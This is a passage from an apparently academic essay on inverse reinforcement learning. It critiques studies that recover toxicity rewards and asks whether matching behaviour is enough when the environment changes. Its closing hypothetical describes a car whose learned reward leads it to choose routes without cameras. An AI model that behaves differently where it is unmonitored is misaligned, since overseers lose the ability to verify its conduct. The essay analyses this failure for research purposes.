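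The recovered rewards agreed with the toxicity labels slightly more often than the original reward did. This is useful for filtering comments, but it is odd evidence of recovery, since a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the original. The researchers also chose harmless outputs as the good examples and toxic outputs as the bad ones, so the examples already reflected the goal of the training. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know how to sort the outputs.

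In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) add a correction to the learned reward, trained only on pairs of texts that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They also require a wider gap between the two scores. They compared the recovered reward with the known true reward using STARC, classification and retraining. Their method did better than standard IRL on several of these measures, and models trained on its reward became almost as non-toxic as those trained on the true reward.

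Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra requirement shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data. This theorem is weaker evidence than the comparison with the known reward, because a reward that ranks two texts correctly by a tiny margin can meet the requirement if all its scores are multiplied by a large enough number, which doesn't change its preferences. They treat each answer as a single decision, so potential shaping and changes in the environment don't arise. This suits detoxifying single replies, but we can learn little from the results about agents that act over many steps.

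### When behaviour is enough

A defender of the rollout method can accept all of this and reply that behaviour is what people care about. Skalse and Abate confirm that ambiguity alone does no harm while a system stays in the environment where it learned. Amin and colleagues point out that if the task never changes, the machine can copy the first demonstration and needs no further help. The film service in the 2026 study didn't have to recover its viewer's reward to recommend films almost as well as the viewer chose them. This defence seems right for a robot in a warehouse where the shelves stay put.

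Judging success this way gives up a major advantage of learning a reward, though. Roboticists wanted the reward because it would still apply when a change in the environment made a copied policy useless. If deployment is so close to the demonstrations that the reward does not matter, copying may work just as well, and by Christiano's argument it will not do better than the person.

It is also hard to keep deployment conditions close to test conditions. An engineer who never thought of cameras would see nothing unusual about a road without them. A system that optimises its reward also influences which situations it meets, as the policies trained from scratch did in the original maze. Suppose the car with weights (0, 1) can choose between two equally long routes, one with cameras and one without. Its reward is 1 per kilometre on the first and 1.3 on the second, so it will take the route without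 cameras, although engineers tested it on roads that had them.
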